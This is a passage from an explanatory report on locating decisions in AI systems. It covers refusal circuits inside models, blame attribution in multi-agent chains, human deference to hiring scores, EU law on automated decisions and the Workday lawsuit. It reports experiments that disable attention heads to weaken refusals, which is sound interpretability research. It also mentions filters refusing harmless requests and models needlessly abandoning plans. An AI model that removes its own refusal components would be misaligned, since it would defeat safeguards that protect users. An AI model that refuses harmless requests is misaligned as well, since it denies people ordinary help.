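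The gate was easy to miss because it ranked 292nd among heads by direct contribution to the final scores. He identified it by swapping head outputs between sensitive and harmless prompts, as in the Dallas example, and measuring how much this reduced the gap between the two prompts in how readily the model would produce the ordinary answer. Swapping in the gate's output from the harmless prompt removed 1.1 percent of the gap in Qwen3-8B, 3.4 percent in Phi-4-mini and 8.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B. When he disabled the gate, most of the later heads he tested contributed less.

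These effects are small and changed little in practice. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test requests both before and after Frank disabled the gate, and it still refused 18 when he disabled 26 heads across several layers. No single component determined the refusals he tested. Frank is the paper's only author and works at a company. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

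*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a related separation in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. Its middle layers represented harmful requests in much the same way in every language, though more strongly in English. The change that produced the refusal came later and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. The cosine between the two directions never exceeded 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The refusal signal grew steadily, from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This separation helps explain how a model can represent a request as harmful in every language and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

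### Expert routers inside one network

That model is a mixture of experts. Some or all of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The layer doesn't use the other experts for that token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large network. This router has little in common with ChatGPT's, which chooses one model for a whole message.

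A single routing choice is very unlikely to settle whether the user gets help. A network with 30 layers that route tokens to experts makes 7,500 such choices when it writes a reply of 250 tokens, not counting those made while reading the user's question. Each choice affects one token at one layer, and attention can bring in information that other experts have added elsewhere.

Naming experts after subjects can also mislead. *RouterInterp* (2026) looked for descriptions of when routers choose each expert and found that no single concept was enough; explaining the choices required combining several features of the text. An expert that often receives medical words may also receive, for example, certain verb endings, so its activation doesn't mean that the network has classified a question as medical.

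*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives evidence that the design of the routing makes little difference to overall quality, but that individual experts within a trained network influence the content of its output. Five networks with differently structured routing predicted text equally well. Within a trained network, about 15 percent of the experts were specialists in categories such as time, geography or finance, and changing their activity changed the output in the matching way. The experts in this study had an unusually simple form that makes them easy to interpret, so ordinary ones may specialize less cleanly.

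### What a location does not establish

Gurnee and colleagues' most useful test for anyone looking for decisions showed that a readable internal state can determine a model's answer to one question and have no effect on another. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout of its internal states. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those states. The model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

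Sonnet 4.5 could break lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the readout, although it must have represented the line's length somehow. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the contents their lens can read account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the internal states. The network may therefore have made a decision even if an auditor finds no trace of it in the readout.

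The effect of removing a component can understate what it does in a normal run, because other components may take over its work. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this compensation the Hydra effect. When they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer changed its output and made up for part of the loss. Compensation might be one reason Phi-4-mini kept refusing after Frank disabled its gate, but the gate may also have contributed little to those refusals. His count of refusals is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

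Finally, the place where patching locates a fact may not be the best place to change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to trace facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, to the middle layers of GPT models, then edited weights in those layers to replace the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited many facts at many layers and found that the strength of the patching effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded at layers where patching had little effect.

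One explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Patching shows which states carry a fact in the unedited network. An edit only has to make the network produce a new fact, and it can do that at any point before the output, provided that later layers do not undo it.

More recent work has not overturned this result, but in one case locating a signal did help to change behavior. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same representations for silent reasoning and for speech, then training it on what it would say about a situation should affect how it acts in that situation. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior then improved in the original situations, without the interruption. The trained concepts appeared in its internal states there, and removing them eliminated most of the improvement. Knowing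 the location helped the researchers choose what to train and where to check the result, but the training could change weights anywhere in the network.

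## Chains of agents: which step fixed the result

When several language models share a task, they exchange text that anyone with the records can read, whereas an investigator looking inside a single network has to infer from lists of numbers which layer determined a word. The step that fixed the result is still hard to find, because each message may look reasonable given the one before it.

### How an orchestrator delegates

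An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. It first frames the task by turning the user's request into a plan or brief. After that, one component acts at a time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, break each turn into four operations, where h is the record of everything that has happened so far:

- agent = g(h) chooses who acts next.
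- x = φ(h) selects what that agent will read.
- y = π(x) is the agent's output.
- h′ = u(h, agent, x, y) adds the result to the record.

The output y depends only on x, so anything φ leaves out cannot influence the agent, however capable the agent is. In many systems the orchestrator controls g, φ and u, and each of the other agents controls only its own π.

Suppose a manager at the pharmacy chain asks an internal assistant how many packs of children's ibuprofen the chain sold last year, and adds that she needs the number for the annual accounts. The chain's financial year runs from April to March. The table shows an invented trace, which records what each component received and returned.

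| Step | Component | Received | Did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The manager's message | Wrote a brief: total packs sold, January to December 2025 |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Its own brief | Chose the database agent and sent it the brief, without the remark about the accounts |
| 3 | Database agent | The brief | Returned twelve monthly figures |
| 4 | Analyst | The brief and the figures | Added them up to 240,000 |
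| 5 | Verifier | The brief, the figures and the total | Confirmed the months and the sum |
| 6 | Writer | The brief and the total | Told the manager that the chain sold 240,000 packs |

The correct total, for April 2025 to March 2026, is 225,000. The wrong assumption entered at step 1, and every later component followed the brief. The verifier found no error because it compared the figures with the brief, not with the manager's message. A second verifier with the same inputs would also have passed the total.

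The writer is the output site, but it only wrote down a number. The mistake could still have been caught after step 1 if the orchestrator had passed on the remark about the accounts. After step 2, no component had information that cast doubt on the year, so in practice that step settled the wrong total.

The orchestrator can also determine the result when it chooses which agent to consult or merges the agents' results. If the retail chain keeps online orders in a separate system and the orchestrator consults only the agent for shop sales, the total will be too low however well that agent works. If two agents return different totals and the orchestrator keeps one, the manager never learns about the other, which may have been correct.

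### When the information arrives, models usually use it

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) measures how much depends on what a model gets to read, though it does not study a chain of agents. In its fictional scenarios, a model makes a choice, news appears afterwards, and a router delivers some of it before a deadline for changing the choice. In one, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces work at a substation that will cut power to the restaurant's district, but the notice names only the substation.

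When the models received decisive news, they changed their choice in 91 to 100 percent of cases, so accuracy depended heavily on whether the news reached them. In the set with indirect references like the substation, half of the 128 choices needed changing. A router that compared news only with the text of the decision delivered 62 percent of the decisive items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's final choice was right 78.9 percent of the time. When Sonnet received all the related news and nothing else, its final choice was right 99.2 percent of the time.

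Sending every agent the whole record is a risky remedy. In another set of scenarios, Qwen3-235B was right 90.7 percent of the time when it received only related news and 78.7 percent when it received everything.

### The Who&When benchmark

Real traces can have more than a hundred steps. Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. The Captain-Agent algorithm assembled 126 of those systems, each for a particular question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team that includes a web browser and a file reader.

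Three experts divided the failures among themselves. For each failure, they named one responsible agent and one step, and explained their choice. They marked 15 to 30 percent of their answers as uncertain, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. They spent about 84 hours on it.

Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest counts. The annotators' guidelines differ slightly from this definition. Annotators had to name the agent that made "the most serious mistake", even if no agent made an obvious one. They worked by reading and discussion, and the procedure did not include rerunning a system with the suspected step corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

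Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it reported an error, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The table shows accuracy when the model was also given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One |
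|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Halving | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

The study's headline accuracy figures, averaged over tests with and without the right answer provided, are 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for finding the step, and they come from different methods. Reading the whole log was the best method for naming the agent, but on the generated systems it found the step less often than random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

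The methods were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified the web browser as the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use that result to decide which component to improve first, even though many of the individual judgments behind it were wrong.

### Results from 2026

Some of the difficulty arises because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. In the pharmacy example, such a log would not show that the verifier never saw the manager's message. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

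The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and a programming agent, with the full input to every step. A language model that could search these traces identified the right component in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54 percent for components and 17 percent for steps. When the model could also rerun parts of the system to test possible causes, it reached 66.7 and 33.3 percent. The improvement for steps is about seven of the 220 failures, so some of it may be luck.

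Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's traces, the model found 52 percent of the errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19 percent of those in the middle third, and 8 percent of those in the first third, where the orchestrator does much of its planning. Orchestrators and planners caused 18 to 29 percent of the failures across the three systems. A wrong brief like the pharmacy's is therefore a fairly common kind of error, and the kind an automatic investigator is most likely to miss.

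*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest scores among these studies, correctly identifying the agent responsible for a failure 72.3 percent of the time and the step 50.0 percent of the time. Its method filters irrelevant details out of the trace, keeps the context in which each suspect step ran, and passes what remains to an existing attribution program. The filter accounts for 8.1 points of the step accuracy.

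Other researchers train models for the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 labeled failures. *StepFinder* (2026) replaces the language model with a small network that reads the sequence of steps. It does better than AgenTracer on Who&When's long Magentic-One logs and worse on the short generated ones.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because they depend on where the labeled errors occur. If 40 percent of the labels in a benchmark pointed to the first step, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 40 percent without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports the gain over a guess based on position. The best step accuracy in the table above, 25.5 percent, is only 6.4 points higher than even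 a random guess would score.

Newer benchmarks also set different tasks. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions one where the task is to find the first failure from which the system could not recover, and work on detecting a decisive error while the system is still running. *RecordRoute* (2026) cites LongRCA Bench, which covers long traces, and CatchBench, where the task is to identify when someone could have caught a failure.

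### Experts who blame different steps

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that most failures have a single cause. They had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts, and 56.1 percent were marked by only one. In one case, the experts disagreed because one expected the system to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code.

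In and colleagues therefore have language models rank the suspect steps and compare the result with the experts' combined ranking, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. On the hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On generated systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are.

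The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A ranking score gives credit for partial agreement, so a model can do well by finding steps that experts criticize without finding the one that decided the outcome. In and colleagues also did not ask which single correction would have rescued the run, and some of the disagreement may be about the quality of the work more than its effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues' annotators used a narrower definition. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies measured agreement differently, so the comparison only suggests that a narrower definition helps annotators agree.

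### Two errors in one run

The definition of a decisive error is ambiguous about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If this means that every later agent also acts correctly, correcting the first mistake always produces a run without mistakes, so the first mistake would always be the decisive one, even if it was a harmless misspelling of a product name.

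It is more informative to change one step and let the later agents respond as they normally would. The table does this for three variants of the pharmacy trace.

| What went wrong | Result if only the year is corrected | Result if only the other error is corrected | Decisive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | Right total | No other error | The year |
| Wrong year, and a verifier that had the manager's message missed it | Right total | Right total | Both; the year is earlier |
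| Wrong year, and the database agent left out online orders | Wrong total | Wrong total | None |

The run in the last row contains two serious errors, but neither is decisive because each is enough to make the total wrong on its own. A developer who tested corrections one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither step mattered. One remedy is to look for the smallest set of steps that would fix the run if they were corrected together. Here, that set contains both steps.

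The middle row would get different labels in the two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the orchestrator's error the decisive one because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still recover until the verifier missed the mistake. A program that learned to give one benchmark's label would get this case wrong in the other.

Chen and colleagues' rule applies when a component is explicitly responsible for checking earlier work, so it considers both what changed the outcome and what each component was supposed to do. Their formal definition selects the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails, much like this report's structural test. It also shares that test's drawback. The writer could have typed 225,000 by accident, so the annotators had to judge which continuations were realistic.

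In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) object to focusing on the first error for a different reason. Some training methods treat every step after it as invalid, which would penalize an agent that was trying to repair the damage. For successful runs, Yang and colleagues propose dividing the credit by Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over many possible teams. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

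### When reruns vary by chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a failed run may succeed when repeated, even if nothing is corrected. The definition of a decisive error does not account for this, because it assigns the corrected run a single result, success or failure.

Suppose a system succeeds in 30 percent of reruns when nobody changes anything. A tester "corrects" ten steps that had no effect on the outcome and reruns the system once for each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. She would almost certainly find a decisive error where none exists, and if she found several, she would follow the rule and choose the earliest.

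She should instead compare success rates with and without the correction. If correcting a step raises the rate from 30 to 70 percent, about 25 reruns of each kind give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing ten suspect steps this way takes about 500 reruns. The answer is still a matter of degree, because 30 percent of corrected runs fail. It also depends on which "correct" action she substitutes for the original.

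### Which components count as agents

Failure attribution can identify the step that spoiled a result without establishing whether the component at that step chose anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for that by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75 percent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent of attempts, and heading left in 30 percent. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start to go left.

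The test also needs a control in which the mouse's position does not depend on its choice, so heading left or right no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse still changes direction whenever the cheese moves, it is not doing so to get the cheese.

The pharmacy's routing rule, with its fixed threshold, fails this test. If the restricted model began to give excellent medical answers and the full model began to refuse, the rule would still send the same questions to the same models. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat, which would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

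Similarly, a trained router keeps choosing the same way after training ends, even if one of its models improves. If its developers retrained it on new records, it would choose differently, so the training process and the router together pass the test. A router that reads current prices is harder to classify, because it does change its choices when a model becomes more expensive.

An orchestrator built on a language model could pass this test without retraining. If a developer tells it that the database agent now leaves out online orders, a capable orchestrator will probably consult another source as well. As a control, the developer could also tell it that the system will discard whatever the agents return, and see whether the warning about online orders still changes its choice.

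In Merimi and colleagues' control cases, the reported disruption would end before the planned activity began, so it made no difference to the result. Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B still abandoned every choice in these cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its choices. Without the control, the high rate at which models changed their choices would look like adaptation to consequences.

A component can determine an outcome without being an agent, as the pharmacy's router did. Only the people who set the router's threshold could have considered the consequences. The orchestrator in the sales example could have considered them itself if someone had told it when the financial year begins.

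### Objections to the causal account

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues do not define which variables describe how the world works, as opposed to what happens in it, so the same system can count as an agent in one diagram and not in another. For example, the router that reads prices counts as following a fixed rule if the diagram treats the price as an ordinary input, but as adapting to the price if the diagram treats it as part of what determines the consequences of a choice. The paper also calls the method theoretical and not usable in practice.

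Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the researcher includes. They discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that follows the critic's advice. A diagram that shows only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world, but the incentive appears when the diagram treats the two parts as one agent. An analysis of an orchestrator that leaves out the agents acting on its instructions could go wrong in the same way.

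The method also has trouble telling cooperating agents apart. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with exactly the same goal, it classified all their decisions as those of a single agent. In the sales example, the orchestrator, the analyst and the verifier all work toward a correct total. If they share exactly that goal, the method would count them as one agent and could not distinguish the one that chose the wrong year from the one that failed to notice the mistake.

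## When a person signs off on what a system has already narrowed

The writer in the sales example reported a total that an earlier step had settled. A person who approves a system's output can be in the same position. Employers and banks usually say this person decides, because she can say no and the letter goes out in her name. That makes her the output site, but whether she is also a decision point depends on which cases reach her and how she handles them.

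Software can settle a case in two ways before the reviewer acts. In *exclusion*, it removes the case before anyone looks at it, so no later verdict can bring the case back. In *deference*, the reviewer sees the case and could disagree with the software's score, but normally follows it. Anyone who knows how the process is set up can detect exclusion, but detecting deference requires evidence about how reviewers behave.

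### One vacancy and 199 rejections

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one post. Software scores them all and shows the hiring manager the top 20, in order. She invites the top five to an interview and hires one of them. The company then sends 199 rejections in her name.

| Rejected applicants | Number | Did the manager see them? | What settled the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 21 to 200 | 180 | No | The software's cut-off |
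| Ranked 6 to 20 | 15 | On paper | The score if she simply followed it, otherwise her own judgment |
| Interviewed but not hired | 4 | In person | Her own judgment |

A human made at most 19 of the 199 rejections, or 9.5 percent. If the manager invited the top five only because of their rank, she made four rejections, or 2 percent.

One vacancy cannot show which figure is right, since a manager who read all 20 applications closely might have picked the same five. A record of 50 such vacancies is more informative because it would include 750 people ranked 6 to 20. If rank had no bearing on her choices, she would invite about a quarter of them, or 188. If she invited only six, her choices almost always matched the ranking, though she might have agreed with the software for good reasons.

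In hiring, the share of low scorers who are rejected is much weaker evidence that the score affects decisions than it would be at a bank. A bank can lend to everyone it considers reliable, so if it refuses nearly all low scorers, the score probably matters, but an employer with one vacancy rejects nearly everybody, whatever the software does.

The cut-off rejected 180 of the 200 applicants, but it made no difference to most of them, because the manager would still have rejected 199 people if she had read every application. It was a decision point only for applicants she would have preferred to the person she hired. Nobody knows how many there were, because she never saw the 180 applications.

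### One recruitment tool in three hiring processes

Brännström and colleagues examined how a commercial AI recruitment tool would change hiring in the municipality whose process they had mapped. They interviewed municipal staff and the tool's provider for more than ten hours in total. They then drew the process and the tool as networks through which information flows, which let them trace any rejection back to the steps that contributed to it.

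The tool removes applicants who fail mandatory requirements, interviews the others by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. By design, it does not use CVs. The provider and the municipality together write a template that sets the questions, the scoring methods and the weight of each score.

The study compares three ways to install the same tool.

| Integration | What the tool replaces | Whom the human reviewers see | Who filters at the ranking stage |
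|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Intake and the check of mandatory requirements | Everyone who meets the requirements | People |
| Assessment | Also the separate scores by recruiter and hiring manager | Everyone who meets the requirements, in ranked order | People, starting from the tool's ranking |
| Full | Also the shortlist meeting | Only candidates above a cut-off | The tool |

The hiring manager makes the final choice in all three, so an auditor who looked only at that step would find no difference. Yet under full integration, no human step contributes to the rejection of applicants below the cut-off, so they are excluded, as the 180 applicants in the example were.

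The danger with assessment integration is that the recruiter and the hiring manager will defer to the tool's ranking. Now, both score every application before they meet, so each arrives with an opinion. With the tool, they would arrive with a ranking neither had produced. They could accept it with no effort, but to override it they would have to read each candidate's full set of answers and scores. Brännström and colleagues therefore expect the ranking to shape the shortlist, even though people would still draw it up.

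That expectation comes from the design of the process, because the municipality had not yet installed the tool and nobody had observed its recruiters using the ranking. The comparison also leaves out the check of mandatory requirements, in which software excludes people in all three versions. Checking for a required license takes little judgment, but a requirement such as five years' experience can exclude a strong candidate whom a recruiter would have let through. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment.

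The study also found that the tool's provider sent a minority of candidates' answers to outsourced human evaluators, and the list that recruiters received did not show which candidates these were. The software scored each answer separately, whereas the evaluators took earlier answers into account. Two candidates could therefore get the same score by different methods, and a recruiter who thought she was relying on software might be relying on a human evaluator's judgment. After the assessment, the provider had to disclose which candidates the evaluators had scored.

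### How far reviewers follow a score

Researchers can separate deference from honest agreement by controlling what the software recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people chose among job candidates in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. The résumés were comparable in quality, and names and memberships indicated each candidate's race. A simulated AI recommended candidates, and in some scenarios its recommendations favored one race.

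In a hiring experiment, participants chose candidates of every race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. Recommendations that favored one group led them to choose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who considered them poor or unimportant. The 90 percent figure is the largest effect, not the average, and the participants were not filling real jobs that they would have to answer for.

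Reviewers do sometimes catch a bad score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show wrong risk scores for some reports. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice. The candidates' answers could help the municipality's recruiters in the same way, but only if the recruiters took the time to read them.

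*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three methods on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database themselves, AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than those from AI alone. Results were also fairer when people deliberated more, so time seems to matter too. If employers chose their own method, some of the difference may come from the employers or the jobs.

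But more human control at the narrowing stage does not always produce a better shortlist. In two experiments on early-career technical hiring, *Better Together* (2025) compared finalists selected with the help of AI interview reports to finalists selected from résumés. The pass rate in the final interview was about 20 percentage points higher for the first group. For example, if the pass rate rose from 30 to 50 percent, interviewers who saw 20 finalists would approve ten instead of six without changing their standards. The earlier stage can therefore change the final verdicts even when the interviewers judge every candidate independently.

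### When a credit score counts as the decision

European law had to settle what counts as a decision because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If only a bank employee's final step counts as the decision, that employee's involvement could take the whole process outside the rule.

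The SCHUFA case began when a German bank refused a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant then asked SCHUFA to erase data, according to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT. According to Verfassungsblog, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score could itself count as the decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, this applies only if the lender draws "strongly" on the score when it establishes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes, protects people whether or not they invoke it. The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal,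 because Article 22 has exceptions. The Court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether one applied.

SCHUFA concerns lenders who defer to a credit score. The German judges found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice had no data of its own on how often that happened, and it set no percentage of refusals at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on the score. It is therefore unclear whether a lender that approves one in five low scorers would meet that test.

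The 180 applicants below the employer's cut-off have an easier argument than the person refused a loan, because no human acts on their cases. The GDPR's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. The 15 applicants the manager saw but did not invite would need the reasoning in SCHUFA and would have to show that she relied strongly on the ranking.

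### The right to an explanation, and a proposal to change Article 22

A second judgment, in case C-203/22, concerns what the person affected can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost ten euros a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that handing over a formula would not be enough.

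The Court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different. This resembles the test for a decision point, except that it varies a fact about the customer instead of a component's output. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

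In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a company could use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states have since left the proposed change to Article 22 out of a draft compromise. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists several planned changes to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. It adds that negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin until Parliament agreed its own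 position, so the old wording still applied.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering a similar dispute under discrimination law. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. He says companies using its tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), several of the rejections came within hours. The speed suggests automation, but an employer's own rule, such as a required diploma, could reject someone just as quickly.

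In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she found Workday was not an employment agency but that the law could treat it as an employer. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring, including rejecting applicants, to its software, which would make Workday their agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so.

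On 22 June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Workday had argued that California's law should not cover applicants and jobs elsewhere. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that this argument failed because the applicants claimed that the scoring and rejection decisions came from Workday's operations in California. At this stage, a court assumes such claims are true rather than testing them.

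In September the applicants asked Lin to certify a class action, which could cover millions of people. According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday ran the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

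Three Workday features are at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two different companies built the features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that most customers never used Candidate Skills Match. It also says there is no proof that its tools evaluated most of the applications.

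The same score can have very different effects. One employer may reject everyone below a threshold, another may read applications in order of score until it has enough candidates, and a third may ignore the score. The age group includes anyone whom the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened", which covers all three situations. To tell these situations apart, the court would need each employer's settings and a record of which applications its recruiters opened. Lin plans a hearing on the class action in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

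### The case for the person with authority

Workday's position rests on a more general principle that whoever has the authority to refuse is the decision-maker. An employer chooses whether to buy the tool, where to set the cut-off and whether to consider applicants below it. The software cannot reject anyone unless the employer lets it. Following good advice also doesn't make the adviser the decision-maker. For example, doctors nearly always act on certain blood tests, but they are still the ones who prescribe the medicine.

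The comparison holds as long as the doctor also examines the patient and can tell when a result looks wrong. It does not fit a bank employee who sees only a score, or a hiring manager who never receives the application. The organization's rules give them authority over the outcome, but they have no practical way to use it in these cases.

The argument is therefore more convincing for firms than for the people who work in them. The company in the example could have shown its manager all 200 applications, so it is fair to hold it responsible for all 199 rejections, but the manager may have had no say over the cut-off. Brännström and colleagues point out that people with the right information still cannot exercise real oversight if they have no mandate to act on it, and that accountability often lies at a different level from the person using the tool. One of the questions they assign to the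 hiring manager is whether she can take responsibility for the decision, given how it was reached. She could get an answer in the municipality's existing process, but under full integration she could not get one for the candidates below the cut-off.

If the decision-maker is whoever has the authority to decide, the applicant's claim is against the employer or bank, and the supplier answers to its customer for a faulty product. Employers would then have a reason to make the human review real. But a bank that has to explain a refusal may not know how the agency computed the score, and the agency that does know would not have to explain the decision to the applicant.

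If the decision is considered to be made where the outcome was settled, the applicant can go directly to the supplier. But the supplier's duties then depend on what its customers do. The same SCHUFA score is an automated decision if one bank follows it, but only information if another treats it as one factor among many. A credit agency would have to know how each lender used its scores before it could tell which rules applied to it.

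A legal system can hold both the vendor and the employer liable. Lin's theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent assumes that the employers had the power to hire and passed part of it to Workday. Holding Workday liable on that basis would not release the employers, although Mobley has sued only Workday.

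## Measuring which component decided

Nobody knows how many applicants in the Workday case lost a job because of a score. To find out, someone would need to know what would have happened to them with a different score, and an employer cannot rerun past hiring. But engineers can usually rerun a software pipeline with one part changed and count the outcomes that differ.

The simplest way to measure which component decided an outcome is to check whether the outcome would have been different without it. This is the but-for test, which courts also use. The definition of a decision point applies this test to a stage's verdict. The test works well for the pharmacy's router, but it fails when two components would each have produced the same outcome.

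### Two filters that would both have blocked

Suppose the pharmacy adds a second input filter, and someone asks the assistant to write a false prescription. Either filter would catch this request.

When the filters run in parallel and either can block the request, both may do so. Removing just one would not have prevented the refusal, so the but-for test identifies neither as the cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim hit by two fatal shots at once.

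If the filters run one after the other, the first blocks the request and the second never receives it. Without the first filter, the second would have blocked the request, so by this test the first filter did not cause the block, even though it was the only one that acted. This is pre-emption, as with the two assassins. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that in both situations, changing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged.

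A customer might complain that the assistant refused a harmless question. An engineer finds the filter named in the log and loosens it, but the customer then gets the same refusal from the next filter.

### The Halpern–Pearl repair

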